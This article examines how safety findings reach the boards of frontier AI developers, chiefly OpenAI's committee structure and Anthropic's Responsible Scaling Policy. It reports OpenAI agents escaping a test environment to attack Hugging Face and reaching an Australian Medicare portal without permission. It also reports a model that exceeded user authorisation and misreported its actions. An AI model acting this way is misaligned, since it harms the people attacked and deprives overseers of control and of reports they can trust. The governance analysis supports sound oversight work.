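# Reporting lines from safety teams to boards at frontier AI developers

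## Boards, safety teams and the findings that pass between them

A reporting line is the fixed route by which a person or team passes information up an organisation. It also determines which senior person decides the team's budget, pay and dismissals. Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their safety teams test those models for dangerous abilities, check whether safeguards work and investigate accidents. The board of directors has final authority over such a company, but most directors work elsewhere and never see a test run. Corporate governance, the field concerned with how companies divide authority and hold people to account for using it, covers how the safety teams' conclusions reach the directors and what the directors must then do. Banks have faced similar questions for decades, and much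 of the vocabulary comes from them.

### What a board does

A board of directors appoints the chief executive officer (CEO), can dismiss them, approves the company's strategy and oversees the people who carry it out. Management, meaning the CEO and the executives below, runs the company day to day, which includes choosing which model to train, hiring researchers and setting the launch date. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where bank supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, gives the most detailed statement of this division for banks in its guidance *Corporate governance* (2026). The guidance gives the board ultimate responsibility for strategy, key appointments and risk management. A footnote defines overseeing something as to "oversee and be satisfied with" it, which takes more than sitting through a presentation.

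An executive director has a management job as well as a board seat, as many CEOs do, while a non-executive director has only the board seat. An independent director is a non-executive director with no tie to the company that would bias their judgement, though rules differ on the exact test.

Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, subgroups of directors with a defined task. Under the Basel guidance, a board may delegate functions to a committee but remains responsible for them. Large banks should have an audit committee, made up entirely of independent or non-executive directors, which receives the main audit reports and checks that managers fix the problems auditors find. They should also have a separate risk committee with an independent chair, which hears regularly about breaches of the bank's risk limits. AI developers seldom promise anything comparable. *Evaluating AI Providers'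 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored 12 companies, credits only three with risk committee oversight at board level. The other nine scored 10 per cent or less. Even the count of three looks too high, since the third-highest score went to Anthropic, whose board receives safety reports but had no designated risk committee.

Even with committees, directors who meet a few times a year know mostly what executives choose to tell them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) describes this as a principal-agent problem. The board (the principal) is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives (its agents) do the work and hold the information, and they may tell directors what they think directors want to hear. Directors can also miss important findings without anyone lying. A forty-page test report can become two pages for a vice-president,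 a slide for the CEO and one sentence in the board papers, and each person who shortens it decides what matters, perhaps with a launch date in mind.

Executives might also withhold information from the board deliberately, which would be more serious. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman, and several directors then left after protests from staff and the public. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had kept important information from them and had lied. Schuett advises treating those reports with caution, and he concedes that it is hard to tell whether a better channel to the board would have changed anything.

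The Basel Committee lists matters that senior management should bring to the board regularly, whether or not a director asks. These include breaches of risk limits or compliance rules, failures of internal controls, and issues that staff have raised through whistleblowing procedures. *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023), a Bank for International Settlements summary of the committee's earlier principles, adds that risk information should be timely, accurate and understandable. Making findings understandable is demanding for a safety team whose directors may never have trained a model.

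### What counts as a safety finding

A safety finding is a documented conclusion that a model has a dangerous capability or tendency, that a safeguard does not work, that an incident occurred, or that the company broke its own safety policy. An engineer's unease about a model's behaviour becomes a finding only when somebody writes down what they observed and what they conclude from it. The following examples are invented but typical.

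The most familiar kind of finding is an evaluation result that crosses a threshold. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. For example, a team might give a new model laboratory problems about a dangerous virus and find that it scores above the level at which the framework requires stronger protection before release.

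A safeguard can also fail a test. For example, a red team, a group whose job is to attack the company's defences, might find a wording that gets requests for help with weapons past the company's filter in most attempts.

An incident is an event that has already happened outside a test of this sort. For example, a criminal group might use the model to break into a hospital's network, and the developer's monitoring staff might not notice until a week later.

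A developer can breach its safety policy without any fault in the model's behavior. For example, it might promise in its framework to finish certain tests before employees use a new model, and a manager might then give two thousand employees access while the tests are still running.

These kinds of finding face different obstacles before they reach the board. Evaluation results leave the most room for interpretation. Schuett notes that the people who evaluate a model during training are often the people who build it, that laboratory results may say little about behaviour in the real world, and that some capabilities go untested. He adds that pausing a model would be extremely costly, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. They may therefore play down a finding before anyone writes it down. A breach of policy is usually easier to establish,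 but the executive who would normally report it to the board may be the one who committed it. If directors receive no finding about a risk such as biological weapons, they cannot tell whether the model passed its tests or nobody ran them, unless someone also reports what the company tested.

### The three lines model

Many companies organise this work according to the three lines model, which divides risk management among those who run an activity, those who oversee its risks, and internal auditors, who check both and report to the board. The model's origins are obscure, but regulators began to recommend it widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, issued the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced that revision with a statement intended primarily for boards, according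 to its *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure is unchanged.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would fill each role in the three lines model at an AI company. The first line makes the product and manages its risks. Research leads in charge of single projects would carry this responsibility at the lowest level, and the chief technology or science officer would carry it at the highest. The second line supplies expertise and monitors and challenges the first. A chief risk officer, who answers for the whole risk process, would head it, with support from lawyers and compliance staff. The third line is internal audit, and the head of that department would run it.

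An evaluation team is harder to place because it can do first-line or second-line work. It does first-line work if it belongs to the research division, tests versions of the model during training and helps the developers fix what it finds. If it tests the finished model separately and can contest the decision to release, it does second-line work. Schuett thought that technical safety and policy teams could take on second-line duties, but that companies should arguably avoid this because such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. The IIA's 2020 paper is less restrictive, since it treats the lines as roles and allows a single team or person to have roles in both. For anyone tracing a finding, the practical question is whether the evaluators' boss is also responsible for delivering the launch.

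In the virus evaluation, the evaluation team records its conclusion that the model has crossed the threshold. The risk officer judges whether the proposed safeguards would reduce the risk to a level the company has said it will accept, and reports that judgement to the CEO and the board's risk committee. The internal auditor checks whether the team ran every test the framework requires and whether anybody moved the threshold after seeing the score, without taking the decision or redoing the risk officer's work. The auditor then tells the audit committee how far it can trust the risk officer's report.

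Only the auditor is fully independent of management. The IIA wrote in 2020 that second-line roles "are never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice is part of management's decisions. The same is true of a safety team, however outspoken its members, if it helps decide what to release.

The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. He found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but their perception is weak evidence that risk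 actually fell. Critics also say that second-line staff are too close to the people who earn the profits, often lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line shows them. The shortage of skill is likely to be worse at an AI developer than at a bank, since few people outside the research teams understand the newest models and, as Schuett observed in 2022, the profession of AI auditor barely existed. The ideas have nevertheless entered AI policy. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, a voluntary agreement, six companies promised internal controls, audits and an independent board committee.

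### Information, access and employment

When a company says that its head of safety "reports to the board", it may mean that the person has a right to send information to directors, that they can meet directors with no executive in the room, or that directors rather than the CEO decide whether they are promoted, paid or dismissed. The Basel Committee asks for all three for a bank's chief risk officer. The officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee, and should be able to meet either of them without executive directors present. The board or the committee should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal, and should review their performance, pay and budget. If the officer loses the post, the bank should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

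A company can easily have some of these elements without the others. A head of safety may write a quarterly report that the CEO's office edits before directors see it, which is a weak form of the right to send information. A private meeting partly corrects this, because a director can ask what the report left out and whether the head of safety would have released the model. But if the CEO sets that person's bonus and can dismiss them at short notice, both people in the meeting know that a frank answer could put the head of safety's pay or job at risk. The reverse also happens, when only the board can remove the head of safety but that person has no regular occasion to tell the board anything.

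Internal auditors, whose work depends on independence, often report to both the board and management. Under the IIA's 2020 paper, the board hires and fires the chief auditor and private sessions are provided for, but the auditor may report to a senior manager for administrative purposes. The Society for Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026) describes it as common for the auditor to answer to the audit committee on substance and to a senior executive on administration. The society, an association of corporate secretaries, general counsel and other governance professionals, objected to treating any fixed set of elements as essential. It argued that companies can secure independence in different ways, and that nobody should judge an audit team insufficiently independent solely because one element is missing.

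Directors who meet a few times a year are poorly placed to judge the daily work of a safety researcher, and a board that managed the whole safety staff would have become management. The Basel guidance largely avoids this problem by limiting the board's control to the heads of a few functions. But this protects only those heads. An evaluator three levels down, who wrote the finding, still depends on every manager in between.

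### Three corporate forms

Which board stands at the end of the line depends on how the developer is set up. Developers use three forms, sometimes in combination.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public benefit. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that benefit and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects part of its board.

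A nonprofit parent is an organisation without shareholders that controls a business. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit parent of OpenAI's business, which is a public benefit corporation. The parent and the business each have a board, so a finding can reach one board but not the other.

Anyone can buy shares in a listed company on a stock exchange, and its shareholders elect the directors. Securities law and exchange rules require the company to publish information about its business and to have an audit committee of independent directors. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, are both listed companies. Alphabet's directors must divide their time between AI safety, advertising, cloud computing and many other matters.

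None of these corporate structures includes a procedure for reporting safety findings to the board. The directors of a public benefit corporation can be as poorly informed as those of any other company, and a listed company's audit committee may spend its meetings on the accounts. Each developer, or a law, has to specify who sends a finding, in what form and how quickly, which directors receive it, and what they must do after reading it.

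## How findings reach the board at OpenAI

OpenAI has put most of the route from safety staff to the board in writing. Its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers the reports that staff write before a release, who reads them and who decides. Much of the document goes back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). No new version seems to have appeared by December 2026, so the April 2025 text remains the best guide to who tells whom.

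### From the test to the chief executive

The framework covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may release such a model only with adequate safeguards. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. Such a model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

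Before releasing any covered model, OpenAI staff run automated tests to find out, for example, whether it gives a beginner real help in producing a known virus. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score at which the model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results, and anything that affects how to read them, into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The current framework does not specify which team writes the report. Under the first version, which OpenAI published in December 2023, the preparedness team did the technical work, testing models for catastrophic risks and reporting regularly to the SAG.

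The SAG decides from the results whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for deeper research, such as laboratory trials or tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work and the risk that remains. The SAG then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

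The recommendation goes to the CEO, or someone the CEO designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The CEO may reject the SAG's advice or decide without it, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. The CEO also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within it. Members therefore lack the protection that the Basel Committee wants for a bank's chief risk officer, and a member who repeatedly opposes launches needs the CEO's goodwill to keep their seat.

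The board becomes involved only after the CEO has made a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may review the CEO's decisions and demand reports and information from management. The CEO can overrule the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and the board can then reverse the CEO's decision or order a different course, but only if the directors know about it.

### What the committee sees without asking

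Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes". That could mean receiving the full file before every launch or seeing a presentation once a year. The framework does not require anyone, at any step, to send the committee the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report or the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

Directors apparently had better access to the SAG's recommendations under the 2023 version, which sent them to management and the board at the same time, according to Sumability's *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems*, a digest of press coverage. Directors could therefore compare the advice with the decision. Under the 2025 text, the advice goes only to management. If the SAG recommended against a launch and the CEO went ahead, the recommendation would be especially useful to directors,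 but it would reach the SSC only if someone chose to send it or a member asked for it. OpenAI's employees may also request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for sensitive information, so the committee's written right to this information is not very different from theirs.

HTML.it's *OpenAI lancerà nuovo comitato di sicurezza "indipendente"* reports that OpenAI made a firmer promise in September 2024. Management would brief the SSC on the safety evaluations for major releases and periodically brief the full board on safety and security. This at least puts a regular item on the committee's agenda, but the briefings are still management's own summary of the evidence.

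OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, commits the company to presenting material updates of that document to the SSC. The updates also go to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the European Union, whose directors oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes. The Preparedness Framework has no such clause. The SAG reviews proposed amendments and makes a recommendation, and the CEO decides, as with a launch. The urgent procedure also has no step for directors. The SAG handles a report quickly, and its chair coordinates the immediate response with management.

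OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, is the latest account of the process. It says that staff's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and that the SSC provides oversight. Under the April 2025 framework, by contrast, the SAG reviews the reports for every covered release. If OpenAI carries the looser wording into the rewritten framework, some findings might not even reach the SAG.

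### Why OpenAI has a safety committee

The Safety and Security Committee grew out of directors' complaints that nobody had told them important things. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and employees forced his return within days, former directors described several such cases. DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024) describes the best-known one, in which the board reportedly learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch through Twitter. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said this in a podcast interview in May 2024. She also said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety procedures.

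The journalist Keach Hagey describes two further cases in her book *The Optimist* (2025). Altman told directors that a joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the joint board had approved it. A director heard about the test in passing from an employee, after a board meeting at which nobody had raised it. Until then, the directors could not have asked for paperwork on the test, because nobody had told them about it.

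Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, pointed to a review that a committee of the new board had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. They also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. These findings do not address the question Toner raised, which was whether the board had received poor information about product safety.

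Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, gave a deposition in October 2025 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He confirmed that he had written a 52-page memorandum for the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He also acknowledged that he had relied on second-hand accounts and that much of his material had come from one other executive, Mira Murati. The memorandum is therefore weak evidence of what Altman did, but it is better evidence of how information reached the independent directors in 2023, when a senior executive with serious concerns about the CEO had to compile a private dossier to raise them.

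The first version of the new committee did little to solve this. OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May 2024 with four directors (Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman) and five of the company's technical and policy leaders. Six of the nine members therefore worked for OpenAI, five of them under Altman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, had resigned earlier in May and accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) observed that such criticism could bring scrutiny of Altman's place on the committee.

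The committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes. OpenAI then announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (16 September 2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Altman left, and the members were now D'Angelo, Seligman, the retired general Paul Nakasone and, as chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI had appointed Kolter to the board earlier that year for his technical knowledge of AI safety. The committee also gained the power to delay a release until management had dealt with its safety concerns. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* contrasts this with its earlier power to make recommendations.

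### The attorneys general's conditions

For a year, until the restructuring of October 2025, the committee's powers rested on OpenAI's own decisions, which a later board could have reversed. OpenAI had promised investors a more ordinary company in which they could hold shares without a cap on profits. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to object. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, the nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the stock of the business, now called OpenAI Group.

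OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 27 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, attached parallel conditions to her statement that she would not object. Under these terms the SSC stays a committee of the Foundation's board, which the company's investors do not control. It oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. It may require safeguards, up to and including a halt to a model's release, even if the CEO has followed the Preparedness Framework and OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

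The terms also require the directors of OpenAI Group to consider only the mission of benefiting humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety or security questions. The chair of the SSC sits on the Foundation's board and may not be a director of the company, but he may attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same AI safety information as its directors. The Foundation had one year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the chair of the SSC, had no seat on the company's board.

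The observer's right means that safety reports to the company's directors now also reach the chair of the SSC, who would otherwise have missed them under the two-board structure. But the right doesn't help him if management has told the directors nothing. Similarly, the power to halt a release is of little use to the committee if it has not seen the SAG's doubts.

Outsiders know little about how the committee has used its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the agreements largely confirmed the authority the SSC already had. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. There is a good reason for this confidentiality, since the committee might hear fewer candid objections if it had to publish them all. But if the committee has never intervened, outsiders cannot tell whether it had no need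 to or lacked the information to recognize the need.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, about six weeks before the deadline to add a second director who has no seat on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He joined the SSC under Kolter and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He kept his post as an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, but will take no part there in matters that concern OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

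In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His subjective estimates of that risk were 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He also asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The SSC now has at least two members, Kolter and Christiano, who could see for themselves where a Capabilities Report's argument is weak.

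Critics focus on the directors who sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page that grades the company a year after the agreement, counts nine of them among the Foundation board's 11 members, with only Kolter and Christiano having no seat on the company's board. Taylor chairs both boards, and two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both in July 2026. The critics accept that OpenAI met the minimum that the memorandum required, but they argue that directors who owe investors a return cannot reliably put the mission first. They also question D'Angelo's independence because court filings show that he held a personal stake in Cerebras, a supplier with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract.

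The Foundation argues that members who are prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance, and it presented Christiano's appointment as building on the commitments to the two states. This does not address the complaint about numbers. A better defence is that the terms of those commitments bar the company's directors from weighing shareholders' interests on safety questions, so a person who sits on both boards has the same legal duty on each when deciding those questions. The overlap also makes it less likely that a finding will reach one board and miss the other. Still, directors may think about the share price despite their legal duty to ignore it, particularly while the company is preparing to list its shares. If the SSC's 2024 members have all stayed on, three of its five members sit on both boards.

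The SSC's oversight may be limited more by its members' time than by their loyalty. In November 2025, the coalition Not For Private Gain questioned what a handful of part-time directors could realistically do. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the memorandum requires the Foundation to give the SSC adequate staff and resources. With its own analysts, the committee could read the test results and draft its own questions instead of depending on briefings from the managers it oversees.

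### The dispute over the preparedness team

Changes lower in the reporting line in July 2026 affected who writes the findings. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left that month, and Saachi Jain replaced him, at first temporarily. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that the company placed the safety department under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. OpenAI kept the post of head of preparedness.

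The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work on catastrophic risks among existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report on 17 August and added OpenAI's denial a day later. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. According to OpenAI, research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. OpenAI and the Financial Times both describe separate senior staff in charge of separate risks, and they disagree mainly about whether a team still exists.

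Two practical effects matter more than the label for how findings reach the board. First, if different people assess biological and cyber risks, someone has to combine their conclusions, and OpenAI's account suggests that this person is presumably Jain. Second, Jain's department belongs to an executive who is also responsible for research. This may well help safety staff influence a model while it is still easy to change. It also moves them closer to the first line, the people who build the product, and a finding that delays a launch now passes through a manager who has research goals to meet. The Preparedness Framework does not rule this out, since it does not assign the Capabilities Report to a particular team.

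### What directors knew in 2026

The release of GPT-6 Astra was the first full trial of the framework's higher threshold. In the first days of August, tests showed a large advance in the model's ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company concluded the previous night that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It began giving customers access two days later.

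In that post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of tests that try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. Other safeguards back up those refusals, but some risk remained, and under the framework the CEO accepts it. OpenAI does not mention the SAG, the SSC or any decision by directors there. It also does not say when the committee learned of the Critical rating, or whether its members approved the release, objected to it or were only told about it.

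There was a particular reason to involve the board, because OpenAI may have breached its own framework. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It also undertook to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. In August 2026 it paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and held back its largest training run until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on whether the requirements OpenAI developed internally that month count as the specified safeguards, and there is a reasonable case on both sides. The managers who decide such a question also have a launch to deliver, so directors should judge a possible breach of company policy for themselves.

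OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what users had authorised or report accurately what it had done. It had planned to launch the model in October 2026. Jain explained the decision to journalists, but the remarks quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* concern the model's behaviour and do not mention the board. Under the framework, management can hold back a model on its own authority, so the decision reveals little about the SSC. It does show that a safety finding can stop a commercially valuable launch at OpenAI. Directors would still want to know about the decision, if only because the company might keep using the model internally. OpenAI did not say whether it would.

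The most serious events of the year happened during internal testing and did not resemble either of these decisions. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Management could not have told the directors whose agents they were before that date, so at least a week of the delay arose below the board, in the monitoring of the tests.

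The delay was longer in a second case. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, so management could not have told the directors until then, at least a month after the event. OpenAI reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, between ten days and six weeks after learning of it. During that time, any directors who knew could have pressed for a faster report.

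OpenAI's published rules set no deadline for telling directors about either event. The Preparedness Framework's reports accompany planned releases, so an accident in a test would not prompt one. Incidents come under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI bases on an internal response plan. Staff assess how serious the event is, notify the "appropriate internal teams", investigate the cause and check whether the law requires a report to the authorities. The published description does not include a report to the SSC or to either of the main boards, though the internal plan may well do so. If it does not, management could wait weeks before informing the directors without breaking any published rule.

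Bonta, who had negotiated the SSC's powers a year earlier, sued OpenAI on California's behalf in November 2026. He described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations. But a court can order it to produce information that the committee has so far kept confidential, including the dates on which directors learned of each incident.

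## How findings reach the board at Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires managers to send safety reports to the directors, whereas the members of OpenAI's safety committee may have to ask for theirs. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Under the policy, two people in management make nearly every decision about a model, and the directors usually hear of these decisions afterwards. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have published much less about what their boards receive.

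### What Anthropic's managers decide and what they send

Anthropic collects its main safety findings in a Risk Report, which it has promised to publish every three to six months. The report covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or sabotaging safety research. For each model, staff describe the tests and their results, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. They also explain whether they think the benefits justify that risk.

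Specialists inside the company draft the report, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the comments then go to the CEO, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether plans for training or release can go ahead. They must then promptly share their decision, the report and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

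The comments may be the most useful part of the file. If a biologist at Anthropic objected that a test was too easy, directors can read the objection next to the disputed conclusion. But they see the comments only after the CEO and the RSO have decided, so acting on an objection may mean reversing a plan already under way.

The RSO approves decisions on training and release, checks major contracts against the policy, ensures that safety work has enough resources and interprets unclear passages. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the post to the first version of the policy, from 2023. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also chief science officer. A co-founder can probably disagree with the CEO more safely than a hired official can, but a chief science officer also has research to deliver, which puts him partly in the first line. The policy gives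 the board no say in the RSO's appointment, pay or dismissal, whereas the Basel Committee wants a bank's board to control all three for its chief risk officer. The policy also has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the RSO and the CEO.

Directors do vote on changes to the policy itself. The CEO and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. At OpenAI the CEO decides on amendments. The Anthropic board's power matters in practice because the company issued five versions between February and July 2026. The July version redefined the threshold for automated AI research so that it is not crossed if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a developer whose model crosses a threshold in some seemingly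 harmless way to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic's directors could refuse such a change.

The board and the LTBT must also explicitly approve a Risk Report, alongside the CEO and the RSO, if a marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. In this analysis, Anthropic compares its model with competitors' models to assess how much its release would add to the danger the world already faces. For example, if a new model gives real help with a dangerous virus, Anthropic could argue that releasing it adds little danger because a rival already sells a model that helps just as much and has weaker filters.

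A comparison that only partly supports the decision does not necessarily need that approval. If managers judge the industry-wide risk to be high and rely partly on such a comparison, they must describe competitors' models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected their judgement. The policy does not specify who decides whether the comparison played a major role. Presumably the CEO and the RSO do, and they would have a reason to understate its role if they expected directors to object. The directors receive the report either way and can dispute that assessment, but only after the two managers have made their decision.

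Outside this case, the policy gives neither the board nor the LTBT a formal vote on a release. The board can still overrule or replace the CEO, as other company boards can.

A test result can also take about seven months to reach a Risk Report if it arrives just after the previous report's cutoff date. Anthropic does not issue a report with every new model. Each report describes the company's position on a cutoff date it chooses, up to 30 days before publication, and the next may come six months later. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed, or within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The duty to send the file to directors applies to Risk Reports, not to these analyses. In the policy, Anthropic promises the LTBT regular briefings between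 Risk Reports, but the only regular update it promises the board in that time is a quarterly one on possible breaches of the policy.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had directors approve evaluations in advance, according to the company's log of changes. The company dropped this in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. Anthropic also used to promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead over competitors, though it can still choose to pause in others. Under the earlier promise, a director could have pointed to a missing safeguard and asked why training had not stopped. Directors must now usually argue with management about whether the benefits justify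 the risk, which is much harder for people who work elsewhere.

### Outside review of the reports

Version 3.2, in force since 29 April 2026, lets the LTBT request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. The review may be public or private. Anthropic must get the trust's approval for its choice of reviewer but only has to consult the board on it. Trustees who doubt a report can therefore get a second opinion without first persuading the CEO or the RSO.

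Unless the LTBT requests one, an outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits too much for an outside safety researcher to meaningfully judge the conclusions. The RSO, the CEO, the board or the LTBT can each declare that a report omits too much. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved must have no close personal ties to anyone who works there.

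In such a review, the reviewer receives the report within a week of its submission to the board and the LTBT, and has 30 days to comment publicly. Directors may therefore discuss a report weeks before they can read the reviewer's comments. Anthropic has said it will try to reverse this order.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did an early review of the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and asked the company more than two dozen questions. They found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Directors without technical training could easily have missed this, because they would have had to judge the reasoning as well as the result.

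### What directors could learn from the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It describes the company's position on 15 July, 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap permitted. Under the policy, directors should also have received the staff's comments on the report.

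The Risk Report disclosed Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally and does not plan to sell. Mowshowitz relates that it scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how far a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Directors might otherwise have heard little about Model 2, because there was no launch for them to discuss. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from very low to low.

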